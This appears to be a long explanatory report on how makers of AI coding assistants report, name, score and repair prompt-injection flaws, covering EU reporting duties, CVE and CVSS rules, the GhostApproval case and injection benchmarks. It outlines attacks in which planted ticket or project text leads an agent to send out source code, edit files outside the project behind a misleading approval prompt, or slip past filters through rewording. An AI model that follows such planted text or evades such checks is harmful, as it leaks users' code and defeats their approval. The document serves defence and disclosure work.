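Makers have mostly decided for themselves whom to tell about a flaw. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act removed part of that choice on 11 September 2026, when its reporting duties began as scheduled (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reported that the platform for submitting reports was live.

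The duty covers vulnerabilities that the maker knows attackers are exploiting, and severe incidents that affect a product's security. According to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due no later than 14 days after a corrective measure is available, and the final report on an incident is due within a month of the fuller notification.

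Suppose Larkspur's maker learns at 9:00 on 1 December that criminals are using the ticket flaw. The early warning is due by 9:00 on 2 December and the notification by 9:00 on 4 December. If the maker releases a repair on 10 December, the final report is due by 24 December.

A researcher's private report does not start this deadline unless it shows that someone is exploiting the flaw. Mindgard's report would not have triggered the duty on its own, even if the rules had applied in December 2025. A reporter who has seen signs of an attack should therefore put them at the top of the report, with dates and evidence.

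The maker submits each report once, to a national security response team, and the platform also sends it to ENISA. Mondaq's *It's LIVE* (2026) explains that the right team is normally the one in the country where the maker makes most of its product security decisions, which may be where it has an engineering office instead of its headquarters. That team passes the report to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. It may delay this in exceptional circumstances, which can matter when a flaw has no fix and wider sharing increases the risk of a leak. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) reports that the duty also applies to products that were on the market before September. National market authorities enforce it.

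Hosted assistants fall partly within the Act. It regulates "products with digital elements", which include remote data processing that the maker designed or took responsibility for and that the product needs for one of its functions. An editor extension or command-line agent sold in the EU is therefore covered, along with the servers its maker built to run it. An assistant that people use only through a website is probably not covered, since the Act generally leaves standalone online services to other EU law. The least certain case is an installed assistant that depends on another company's model. Its maker would have to report an exploited flaw in the assistant, but may not have to report a weakness that lies only in the model.

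Organisations that support open-source projects have to report to the extent that they help develop the product, but someone who publishes a free skill as a hobby generally has no such duty. If that person does not answer a report, the marketplace or registry that lists the skill may be the only party able to act, by removing it.

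## Deciding whether a report is a vulnerability, and naming and scoring it

When the tester's report arrives, someone at Larkspur's maker has to decide whether it describes a vulnerability, a setting the customer chose, or a weakness shared by every product built on a language model. The decision also affects customers, whose scanners and advisory feeds pick up flaws that have a CVE ID but usually miss the rest.

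### The tests a maker applies

The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability covers exploitable weaknesses and also conditions or behaviour that "allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Most arguments about AI components are about what that policy is. A database has fairly clear rules about who may read what, but an assistant's rules are scattered across its documentation, its dialogs and its users' expectations. The maker therefore first has to work out which boundary the product was supposed to enforce.

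Makers differ on what counts as a vulnerability. Microsoft (2023) decided that planting an instruction in a prompt is a vulnerability if it makes the model perform a completely different task, but planting irrelevant information is not. The CVE rules also require a security impact, such as more access for the attacker. A ticket that makes Larkspur answer in verse might count under Microsoft's test but not under the CVE Program's. The tester's ticket counts under both because it makes Larkspur send source code to a stranger.

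A promised boundary also has to be one that the product could reliably keep. Under the rules in force since 25 August 2026, getting past an inherently imperfect detection technique normally doesn't count as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. For example, if Larkspur scans tickets for suspicious sentences, new wording that gets past the scanner is not a vulnerability in itself, but it becomes part of one if it also leads Larkspur to send files without the approval prompt that the maker promised.

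The CVE Program's AI working group has reached a similar view. In October 2025 the CVE Board reviewed the group's draft playbook, which covers prompt injection and flaws in loading model files. According to *No CVE, No Problem*, a post by the security vendor Zafran, the group suggested early on that prompt injections that merely evade detection should generally get no CVE ID. Those that produce a classic security weakness, such as exposure of personal data, can get one.

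The maker next has to ask what the user agreed to. If a developer reads an accurate prompt and allows a command, the maker can reasonably treat the command as the developer's decision. Larkspur's user had allowed web access, but probably understood that as permission to read documentation, not to upload a project.

The maker also has to find where the fault lies. If it is in the configuration, the CVE rules apply. Under them, CNAs should treat a default setting as a vulnerability if it behaves in a surprising, poorly documented way or lets an attacker exploit the product directly, but should not treat a well-documented change by an authorised user as one. The payments company had let Larkspur run any Python program without asking. The maker has grounds to decline the report if the tester's attack needs that permission, but not if the attack works with the default settings.

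When the model itself seems to be at fault, NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* suggests asking whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that broke a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an ID would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA expects the answer to both to be no almost always. It compares the model to a database behind a website with a SQL injection flaw, where the database works as designed and the website needs repair. By the same reasoning, if loading a model file runs code, the flaw is in the format or the library that loads it. The PyTorch flaw described earlier has a CVE ID as a flaw in the library.

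NVIDIA allows one possible exception. If an attacker poisons the training data to plant a hidden trigger, the result is a specific, identifiable file that users can remove. A hosted model may be another exception if a new version follows planted instructions far more often than the old one did. That problem is specific to one version, and a name for it could help customers. NVIDIA's argument is strongest for weaknesses that all models share.

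### When a flaw gets a CVE ID

A maker that is a CNA gets the first chance to assign an ID to a flaw in its own product. If the flaw is already public and the maker refuses, or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a *Root* (an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs) must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If one does, the Root must have another CNA assign an ID within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. If the flaw is still private and the maker denies that it is a vulnerability, the person who asked for the ID must use the dispute procedure.

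That procedure can overturn a maker's decision. In January 2026 the CVE Board discussed a case in which a vendor did not consider a reported issue a vulnerability, the researcher's side disputed this, and the CNA acting for the researcher eventually published the record. The minutes don't name the parties. Participants stressed that the 72 hours for assigning an ID begin after someone has determined that a vulnerability exists, not when the report arrives.

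The August revision also requires a CNA to offer a way to request an ID that does not restrict assigning or publishing it. A CNA that doesn't offer one loses its right of first refusal. This may help people who report to companies that send everyone to a private bounty programme. CNAs that can't decide after a good-faith effort should lean towards assigning an ID.

Flaws in hosted services fall under a looser rule. CNAs should disclose a flaw and assign an ID if it could cause significant harm or if anyone other than the maker has to act or assess their risk. When the maker repairs a server and customers have nothing to do, the potential for significant harm is the only strong reason left to publish. If the maker publishes a record and every product listed in it exists only as a hosted service, it must add the tag "exclusively-hosted-service", which means that customers have nothing to install.

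OpenAI (2025) applies a stricter version of this in its assignment policy. It generally assigns IDs to flaws in software it distributes but not to problems on its servers, and it excludes jailbreaks, misconfigurations and extra layers of defence. A flaw in Codex CLI could therefore get an ID, while the same mistake in a service behind it might have no public record. This is convenient for customers who only want to know what to install, but less so for those who need to check whether someone read their source code, because they have a risk to assess even when there is nothing to update.

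If several products contain the same vulnerable code, the rules require a single ID for the flaw. If each product's maker wrote its own faulty version, each version should get its own ID. A flaw in an internal skill that a company never made publicly available should get no ID, however severe it is.

### GhostApproval and its six verdicts

Makers can apply these tests to nearly the same facts and disagree. On 8 July 2026 the security firm Wiz published the weakness mentioned earlier, which affected six coding assistants. An agent could make changes outside the project, and the approval prompt did not show their true target. Wiz's *GhostApproval* lists each maker's decision as of that day.

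| Assistant | Maker's decision | CVE ID | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | Vulnerability, high severity | CVE-2026-12958 | Language server 1.69.0, 27 May |
| Cursor | Vulnerability, critical | CVE-2026-50549 | Version 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | Vulnerability | Google was considering one | 22 May |
| Augment | Acknowledged the report on 24 February, then no news | None | None announced |
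| Windsurf | Acknowledged the March report on 23 June, then no news | None | None announced |
| Claude Code | Outside the threat model; closed as "informative" | None | Current versions show a warning |

ITPro reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the weakness.

A *threat model* is a maker's account of which attacks its product should withstand. Anthropic rejected the report on the grounds that the user had consented twice, by trusting the folder at the start of the session and by approving the edit. This position is coherent, since a trusted project can often run its author's code anyway. If every bad outcome in a trusted folder counted as a flaw in the assistant, there would be no clear limit on what counts as a flaw. Anthropic also seems to have applied this standard consistently. GitLab's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) describes a different Claude Code flaw, which let the program write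 outside the project without prompting the user, and that flaw received an ID.

The first argument against the rejection is that Claude Code asks about individual edits even in a trusted folder, so trusting the folder cannot have covered them all. If the prompt names a harmless file but the edit changes a different one, the user has not approved the edit that was made. Wiz classifies this as misrepresentation of critical information in the user interface (CWE-451), in addition to the old mistake of following a link without checking where it leads. Wiz also found the real target identified in the model's written reasoning, so the program could have shown it to the user.

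AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) covers both the GhostApproval weakness and a related flaw that lets a project's configuration run commands after the user has agreed to trust the workspace. AWS gave the second flaw an ID too, although the user had consented. Treating a flaw as a vulnerability despite consent is also the better reading when a prompt shows the wrong target. As Mindgard told Cursor, customers are responsible only for decisions the software shows them. The argument that the user accepted the risk by trusting the workspace is stronger for flaws that never reach a prompt, such as a test suite in a trusted folder that runs hostile code.

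The dates complicate Anthropic's case. Anthropic told Wiz on 7 July that a warning about such links had shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before the report. But Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected. The warning may have missed the case that Wiz tested, but neither company has explained the difference. Anthropic's February reply also relied on the threat model and did not mention a warning, which would have been the simpler answer.

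Threat models can change quickly under pressure. On 23 February, Cursor rejected reports of two related flaws from the security company Cato Networks (2026) because Cursor's threat model didn't account for misuse of MCP servers. Cato escalated the reports, Cursor reopened them on 26 February, and in June both flaws received IDs and critical ratings. Wiz lists one of those IDs, CVE-2026-50549, for its own report. Mascellino (2026), in *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*, notes that Wiz presents the matter as a design question the industry hasn't settled.

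### How a name can hide the cause

A CVE record must give the flaw's type or cause, normally as a CWE entry. A flaw in an AI assistant often begins with planted text and ends with a command, so the CNA can classify it by either one. Vendors often choose the command. Microsoft, for example, filed the Copilot settings flaw, CVE-2025-53773, under command injection (CWE-77). A later flaw in Copilot and VS Code, CVE-2026-81380, is also described as command injection, although its effect is to disclose information.

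Prompt injection has had its own entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) since late 2024. The entry, CWE-1427 (*Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*), covers products that build prompts from outside text in such a way that the model can't tell that text from the developer's instructions. In mid-November 2026, a public database run by CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, listed 29 CVE records that cite CWE-1427. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) put the whole CVE list at 327,000 records in April, so fewer than one record in ten thousand cites the prompt-injection weakness.

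The low number doesn't mean that such flaws are rare, because a CNA can correctly classify one under CWE-77, the broader entry that includes CWE-1427. According to the guidance for CWE-1427, a different entry may also fit better when the text comes from a third-party source that the product should not have trusted, as in most attacks on coding assistants, including the one on Larkspur. One way round the problem is to list both entries. Of the 29 records, the one for CVE-2026-123653, in the coding agent DeepSeek-Reasonix, lists CWE-1427 together with CWE-349 (accepting untrusted data along with trusted data).

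A company that searches by CWE for prompt-injection flaws in its tools will miss the Copilot settings flaw, whose record cites only CWE-77 (command injection). Researchers have the same difficulty. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) presents a system of several agents that sorts records from 2021 to 2025 into flaws unrelated to AI, flaws in the AI supply chain and attacks on models. Naming only the last step of an attack has some merit, because the permission to run a command is often the part that the maker can fix. But the CVE rules let a record give several causes, so the maker could easily list both prompt injection and command injection.

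### Two scores, line by line

CVSS version 3.1 combines eight judgements about a flaw. Seven have numerical weights, and the eighth, scope, determines which version of the formula applies. MITRE publishes the values for the Copilot settings flaw, and STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Information Disclosure Vulnerability* lists the values for CVE-2026-81380.

| Metric | What the scorer decides | CVE-2025-53773 | CVE-2026-81380 |
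|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker has to be | Local, 0.55 | Network, 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low, 0.77 | High, 0.44 |
| Privileges required | Whether the attacker needs an account | None, 0.85 | None, 0.85 |
| User interaction | Whether another person has to do something | Required, 0.62 | Required, 0.62 |
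| Scope | Whether harm spreads to parts under a different authority | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | How much the attacker can read | High, 0.56 | High, 0.56 |
| Integrity | How much the attacker can change | High, 0.56 | None, 0 |
| Availability | How much the attacker can disable | High, 0.56 | None, 0 |

The top four weights give an exploitability score:

- CVE-2025-53773: 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.83
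- CVE-2026-81380: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.62

The bottom three give an impact score. The formula multiplies together what each kind of harm leaves intact, subtracts the result from 1 and multiplies by 6.42:

- CVE-2025-53773: 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44) = 5.87
- CVE-2026-81380: 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 1 × 1) = 3.60

The base score is the sum, always rounded up to one decimal place. The settings flaw's 7.71 becomes 7.8 (High), and the disclosure flaw's 5.22 becomes 5.3 (Medium). Nearly all of the difference comes from impact. Microsoft rates the Medium flaw "Important" on its own severity scale.

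In CVSS, "Local" also covers attacks in which the victim opens something harmful on their own machine. Text planted in a project fits that description, even if it came from a stranger's bug report. A scorer who thought the text arrived over the network would choose "Network" (0.85) instead, which would raise the score from 7.8 to 8.8 with no change in the facts.

### What the score leaves out

Similar flaws can get very different scores when scorers have different versions of the attack in mind. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-12958* (2026) gives Amazon's GhostApproval flaw 7.8, with the same base values as the Copilot settings flaw. Intruder's *CVE-2026-50549* gives Cursor's flaw 9.8, because the scorer chose a network attack with no user interaction. Wiz had described a user who clicks to accept the change, but CVE Program's *CVE-2026-50549* (2026) describes a write that happens without approval, which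 explains at least the choice about user interaction. A customer who compares the two scores will conclude that Cursor's flaw was much worse, though much of the gap comes from the scorers' different assumptions.

Changing the CVSS version can matter as much. OSV's *GHSA-vp62-r36r-9xqp* (2026) scores the Claude Code flaw that skipped the prompt at 10.0 under CVSS 3.1 and 7.7 under CVSS 4.0. The 3.1 vector records no user interaction, while the 4.0 vector records that a user has to take part passively and that certain conditions have to hold.

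Even a careful published CVSS score leaves out the assistant's permissions on a particular machine, which the customer's own inventory records. The customer can adjust the score for its own systems with CVSS's optional environmental metrics.

The score also barely reflects the attack's success rate. The nearest metric is attack complexity, which has only two values to cover the whole range of rates that Liu and colleagues measured. For the Copilot settings flaw, changing the complexity from low to high would reduce the score only from 7.8 to 7.0. Such a small reduction is arguably appropriate, since an attacker can plant the same sentence in a thousand projects and loses almost nothing when an attempt fails.

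An assistant that can edit shared repositories could copy a planted instruction into projects that other developers' assistants will read. CVSS 3.1 also has no field for this kind of spread. Version 4.0 added an optional field for whether an attacker can automate the attack across many targets, but it doesn't affect the score, and Intruder's entry for Cursor's flaw leaves it undefined.

### Scores for agents, and decision trees

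OWASP has proposed an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to fill some of these gaps. It combines the flaw's CVSS score with a rating of the agent, based on traits such as how independently it acts, which tools it can use, whether it keeps memory between sessions and how much its behaviour varies. Larkspur with a powerful token would score higher than a read-only assistant with the same bug.

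These traits are hard to score because they depend partly on the customer's setup. The maker publishes one number and has to assume a typical customer, whereas the payments company knows what its own Larkspur can reach. Unpredictability is also hard to score, because CVSS gives a lower score to an attack that works only under uncertain conditions, while AIVSS gives a higher score to an agent whose behaviour varies. Both choices are defensible, since the first concerns a single attempt and the second concerns how well a maker can vouch for its product, but one combined number makes it hard to see which consideration affected the score more.

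*SSVC* (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) uses a decision tree instead of a numerical score. The user answers a few questions and arrives at an action, such as updating immediately or at the next routine opportunity. CISA answers three of the questions in many CVE records, and the user answers the rest, which concern their own organisation.

| Flaw | CVSS 3.1 | Exploitation so far | Can attackers automate it? | Control gained |
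|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-53773, Copilot | 7.8 | None | No | Total |
| CVE-2026-50549, Cursor | 9.8 | None | Yes | Total |
| CVE-2026-123653, DeepSeek-Reasonix | 6.3 | Public demonstration | No | Partial |

SSVC's separate answers are easier to dispute and correct than a score. For the Copilot flaw, CISA recorded no exploitation on 13 August 2025, even though the CVE record already linked to the Embrace The Red post with its demonstration. Anyone who reads the record can see that "public demonstration" would have been the better answer. However, SSVC has no question about success rates or the assistant's permissions, so the user has to consider the permissions when judging how much the organisation depends on the affected machine. SSVC is probably more useful than AIVSS for a customer with a good inventory, while AIVSS may suit a maker that wants to compare its own agents.

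### AI companies that assign CVE IDs

AI models are finding flaws faster than people can name them. In April 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads vulnerability coordination at CISA, said that AI companies should have a larger role in the CVE Program. By then, the number of new CVE records for 2026 was 27.9% higher than at the same point in 2025.

The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets selected AI companies act as CNAs, which assign CVE IDs, for an initial six months. The programme will then review the results and may extend, change or end the pilot. OpenAI is already a CNA for its own products, but a company in the pilot can also assign IDs to flaws that its models find in other people's software. It has to supply evidence that others can reproduce, have a human validate each finding, name the weakness type and, where feasible, propose a repair.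 It may not assign an ID if the supplier is itself a CNA, so a participant other than OpenAI couldn't assign one to a flaw in OpenAI's Codex CLI.

If the supplier isn't a CNA, the participant must first tell it about the flaw and say that the supplier can choose any CNA to assign the ID. If no CNA has assigned one after 72 hours, the participant can assign the ID and publish the record itself. For example, if a model finds a flaw in the payments company's ticket connector and the AI company writes to the connector's author at 17:00 on a Friday, the AI company can assign the ID from 17:00 on Monday if no CNA has done so.

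Three days is enough time to choose who will assign a flaw's CVE ID, but rarely enough to repair the flaw. A CVE record needs a public reference with information about the flaw, so publishing the record discloses at least an outline of it. The pilot separately requires participants to run a coordinated disclosure process for medium- and high-severity flaws and to minimize avoidable exposure before a repair. These rules suggest that a participant should reserve the ID after 72 hours and usually hold back the record until a fix exists, though the wording doesn't require the participant to wait.

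The pilot is also stricter about marginal findings than the general rules, under which CNAs should assign an ID when in doubt. Participants should not assign one if outsiders could reach the flaw only in an installation that is unsupported or has no meaningful relevance to security in practice. This should keep out many of the technically correct but useless findings that a model can produce in bulk. For AI components, participants must still judge which settings people really use, and developers loosen their assistants' settings in ways that makers neither support nor expect.

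The programme encourages participants to look first at widely used products, suppliers that don't respond and areas where a bug bounty has closed. Many plugins and MCP servers fit at least one of these descriptions. Their authors may first hear of a flaw from an AI company, in a message that gives them three days to choose who will name it.

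## Repairing the flaw and checking the repair

Larkspur's maker has accepted the tester's report and now has to change the editor extension, the service behind it, the model, or the default settings. Some of these changes guarantee much more than others, and some take effect only after every customer has acted.

### The maker's choices, from strongest to weakest

| Repair | What it would mean for Larkspur | What speaks for it | Who must act |
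|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the capability | Larkspur can no longer send anything to an outside address | Closes the route whatever the model does | Maker, then every user who has to update |
| Enforce a limit in ordinary code | The program asks before any file goes to a new address | Works for every wording of the attack | Maker, then every user who has to update |
| Change the default | Web access stays off until someone turns it on | Protects people who never open the settings | Maker; users who chose the old setting must change it themselves |
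| Filter input on the server | A scanner holds back suspicious tickets | Protects everyone within hours | Maker only |
| Train the model to resist | The model follows planted sentences less often | Helps against attacks that nobody has reported yet | Model's provider, and any maker that has to switch to the new version |
| Retire the product | The maker ends support and names a successor | Saves the cost of repairing old code | Every user, who has to move |

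Removing a capability means losing a feature. For RoguePilot the loss would have been small, since developers would need only one extra click if the platform stopped sending issue text to the assistant automatically. Larkspur's web access is harder to give up because developers use it to read documentation, but a partial removal may be enough. Larkspur could be limited to a fixed list of documentation sites, which would stop it from sending stolen code out by opening other addresses.

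GitHub responded to Stepankin's tests of VS Code partly with ordinary code. According to The Stack, the editor now makes users confirm any file read or write outside the open project, and users can select which tools the model may call. A check like this depends on what the call would do, so rewording the planted text doesn't help an attacker. It fails if the program has another route that the check doesn't cover. It also adds to the many prompts users already see, and Stepankin thinks it is too early to cut the number of confirmations.

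A new default requires little of users, but it often fails to protect the people most at risk. Someone who set Larkspur last spring to allow everything will probably keep that setting after the update, unless the maker overrides it.

Filters are fast but easy to get around, because an attacker can keep rewriting the text until it passes. Liu and colleagues expect real attackers to use hidden characters, instructions spread over several steps, and plausible pretexts. Wording that merely gets past a filter normally receives no CVE ID, so a maker that repairs a flaw with a filter alone may never have to tell anyone when the filter stops working.

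Retirement comes last because it does not repair the flaw. When Google decided not to fix Plugin4Shell in Gemini CLI, every installed copy kept the flaw until its user moved to another agent.

A sensible maker would combine several fixes instead of relying only on the highest row it can manage. It would turn on a filter the same afternoon, write the check while the filter provides temporary protection, and ask the model's provider for better resistance as a third layer. It would not treat the flaw as fixed once the filter is on.

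### Why a more resistant model does not close the flaw

If each attempt at an attack succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Suppose training lowers Larkspur's rate to 1%. Each attempt takes one support ticket, so an attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once with 10 tickets, 63% with 100, and 95% with 300.

Real attempts are not fully independent, and Anthropic's older results give an idea of how much that matters. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63.0% within 100. The formula would have predicted 38% within ten and 99% within 100. Probably some attacks almost never work on a given model, however often someone repeats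 them, while others work readily. (The 63.0% matches the figure in the previous paragraph by coincidence, since the starting rates differ.) The formula therefore overestimates the risk from one attacker who keeps repeating the same trick. It fits better when attackers vary the trick or target many users.

The rates have fallen a long way since then. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results for Claude Opus 5, released in July, on Gray Swan's benchmark for *indirect* injection. In indirect injection, the planted text reaches the model through a document, web page or tool, as in the attack on Larkspur. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) adds the test conditions and the results for browsing. For OpenAI's models, TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and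 Agent Risks* gives the August rates, and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) gives the October rate.

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan: 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios (coding, tool use, graphical interfaces) | 0.2% on one attempt; 2.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser test, 129 scenarios | 3.70% for the model alone; none with added safeguards |
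| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same Gray Swan benchmark | 20.0% within 15 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own test environments | 3.77% on average |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's own tests, published 7 October | 2.87%, the remainder of its 97.13% robustness score |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which succeeded Opus 5 in September, reports that the newer model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every injection test in the document. It also reports that, in tests without the finished product's added safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused openly malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated.

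Only the two Gray Swan rows allow a direct comparison between makers. The other rows come from attacks that each laboratory ran in its own environments, and TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use. Results also depend heavily on how the model is used. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. In a graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and an attacker allowed 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. The coding result alone would therefore badly mislead a customer whose assistant also operates a browser.

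Outside testers tend to find higher rates, and they have an incentive to. PromptArmor, which sells protection against these attacks, tests models on long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. Its *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a result the company says no other known benchmark had produced.

Even the best rate in the table is a poor basis for calling a flaw repaired. If attackers plant a sentence that 1,000 assistants read once each, a rate of 0.2% gives two expected successes, whether or not the attempts are independent. That would be enough for an attacker who doesn't care which developer's credentials they get. The rate can also rise or fall when the provider replaces the model, and Larkspur's maker can't easily vouch for a repair that the provider can undo by accident.

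It is still worth improving the model's own resistance, which helps against attacks that nobody has thought to check for and makes the other layers more effective. In Anthropic's browser test, the safeguards that reduced successes from 3.70% to none examined what the model was reading and used a separate program to review risky actions. In a similar comparison that Anthropic published for Opus 4.5, an attacker with 100 tries per environment succeeded in 8.0% of attacks on the model alone, 7.6% with the older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. In that case, the surrounding software reduced successful attacks more than a whole model generation had. But these safeguards also depend on judgments about text and actions, so they can be wrong too. In the graphical interface, Opus 4.6's safeguards cut the success rate over 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%.

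### Two repairs that did not hold

Microsoft repaired the Copilot settings flaw, CVE-2025-53773, in August 2025. On 20 November, 100 days after publishing that flaw, it published a second one, CVE-2025-64660. On 27 November Ari Marzouk posted that he had bypassed the August repair and told users to install Microsoft's newer fix for the second flaw. Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025) reproduces his post.

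According to The Hacker News, planted text got around the August repair by leading Copilot to edit a workspace file instead of the project's settings file. A workspace file describes a group of project folders and can override their settings. The repair had protected one setting but still let Copilot edit files that control the editor.

Testing variants would probably have caught this. Engineers would list every file from which VS Code reads settings or starts a program, then try the original attack on each. When the first fix came out, the Embrace The Red post had already named two other kinds of file with the same problem, which could have started the list. The better repair is to block unapproved edits to every file on the list and add new configuration files to it by default. Marzouk, who had apparently found the first flaw independently, was also an obvious person to ask for a retest,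 because someone who has spent months attacking an editor will usually be quick to try related files.

A customer comparing the public records would be unlikely to realize that the second flaw bypasses the fix for the first. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, classifies the second flaw as improper access control and lists VS Code before version 1.106.2 as affected. The first flaw's record lists command injection as the cause and Visual Studio 2022 as affected.

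Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI agents and workflows, only partially patched CVE-2026-33017 in its first release after the advisory. Customers who installed that release and closed the ticket were still exposed, and arguably worse off than before, because they had stopped looking. A maker can check for this by installing the release exactly as a customer would, running the reporter's original attack against it, and having the reporter do the same before the advisory lists any version as repaired. Tests that cover only the changed lines of code can pass while the attack still works.

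The two nearly identical Claude Code flaws involving Yarn seem to come from the same habit of repairing only one instance. When a second report resembles the first, the maker should search the whole program for other code that relies on the same assumption.

### How many tests a repair needs

A few well-chosen tests can give good evidence that a repair in ordinary code works. One attempt per route will show whether Larkspur's program asks before it sends a file to a new address. The engineers should make the model request the upload directly rather than rely on a planted sentence to trigger the request. Otherwise, if the model happens not to follow the sentence, the test won't reveal a broken check.

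Checking a repair that only lowers an attack's success rate takes many more attempts. Suppose a new model reduces the success rate of the tester's attack from 35% to 5%, and the maker tries the attack 20 times. There is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that every attempt fails, and the maker may then mistakenly announce a complete repair.

If n independent attempts all fail, the attack's true success rate is below roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence. After forty failed attempts, the maker can conclude only that the rate is under about 7%. Showing that it is under 1% takes 299 failed attempts, and under 0.2% takes about 1,500. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's zero successes in 129 browser scenarios would be consistent with an attack that works in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios. Automated testing makes this many attempts practical, but the results apply only to the attacks tested. The maker needs fresh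 wordings for each round, since a model or filter may have learned the old ones.

The maker should keep the tests and run them again whenever the model changes, even if the extension has not changed. For Larkspur, this means the maker has to treat a new model as a release.

### Repairs that agents write

*Agents on the Patch Path* measures how visible agents' repair work is in public code. The study collected all 35,774 advisories that GitHub had reviewed by 23 September 2026 and found available repositories for 31,226 of them. It searched those repositories' histories for four kinds of evidence: accounts that belong to known agents, commit messages that credit an agent, instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, and agents' configuration files. It then matched the results to the commits that the advisories cite.

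This produced 498 advisories, from which the researchers removed 29 because a person's name had been mistaken for an agent's. Of the 469 that remained, 448 had direct evidence, meaning an agent's account or a credit in the commit. The other 21 had only the weaker evidence of instruction or configuration files. Claude appeared most often, followed by Copilot and Cursor. Among the advisories, 200 were of high severity and 49 were critical.

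The 469 make up about 1.3% of the collection. The real share of agent-assisted repairs may well be higher, because developers can omit the credit. Most of the 469 date from 2026, when the database was growing quickly anyway. It gained 10,492 reviewed advisories in under nine months, compared with fewer than 3,700 in each of the three previous years.

The study also examines whether agent involvement is associated with faster handling. GitHub took a mean of 21.95 days to review the agent-linked advisories and 19.45 days to review others published in the same months, with no clear difference between the two groups. Advisories published from July 2022 to August 2025 took a mean of 35.23 days, about 13 days longer than the agent-linked ones. More than half of that gap arises because more of the recent advisories came through GitHub's own reporting form, which leads to a quicker review. These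 times measure GitHub's review of the advisory, and the study does not test whether the repairs worked.

Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026), in *PRECEPT*, tested whether an agent that has just repaired a weakness will avoid writing it again. They ran Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code on the same model, Qwen3.6, and chose 14 Python tasks on which every agent had written working but insecure code. Each agent saw the failing security tests, but not the name of the weakness, and tried to repair its code. It then did zero, three or six unrelated tasks, followed by two new tasks prone to the same type of weakness.

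The agents repaired their code in 36 of 42 cases (85.7%). In a new session, they wrote the same type of weakness in 26.7% of runs, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen the earlier failure. The repair therefore did almost nothing to prevent the weakness from recurring.

Keeping the repair in the same conversation helped with close variants of the original task, where the rate fell from 36.7% to 13.9%. It did not help with different tasks that had the same weakness. The agents could save lessons in an instruction file for later sessions, but none did so unprompted. When the researchers asked, the agents wrote a note in 28 of 36 cases, and 13 of those notes were about specific functions or fields in the old task.

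Giving the agents all 218 of OWASP's secure coding principles lowered the rate only to 24.2%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Restating the relevant principle for the kind of code at hand lowered it to 16.7%. PRECEPT, the team's own method, automates this step. It rewrites the published principles where an agent goes wrong, and keeps a rewrite only if new runs produce more secure code and nearly as much working code. It lowered the rate to 11.5%, compared with 15.0% for the agents' own notes.

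The numbers come from small Python tasks that the researchers selected because the agents failed them, and from a model that most Codex and Claude Code customers don't use. Stronger models may start from a lower rate. Whether agents lose the lesson between sessions probably depends less on the model, because a new session starts without the old conversation and none of the three agents wrote anything down on its own.

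A maker should not trust an agent with the next feature just because it has repaired one flaw. If an agent fixes a Larkspur file tool that followed symbolic links out of the project, the maker should add a rule to the project's instructions that covers every function that opens a file, and a test that runs on each code change. The rule works only if the agent applies it, but the test will fail if the flaw returns, whoever wrote the code. A person should also read the repair. Guo and colleagues cite a finding that 58.2% of agent-written change requests in popular GitHub projects received no explicit review, which is a worrying base rate for security fixes.

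### What a useful advisory contains

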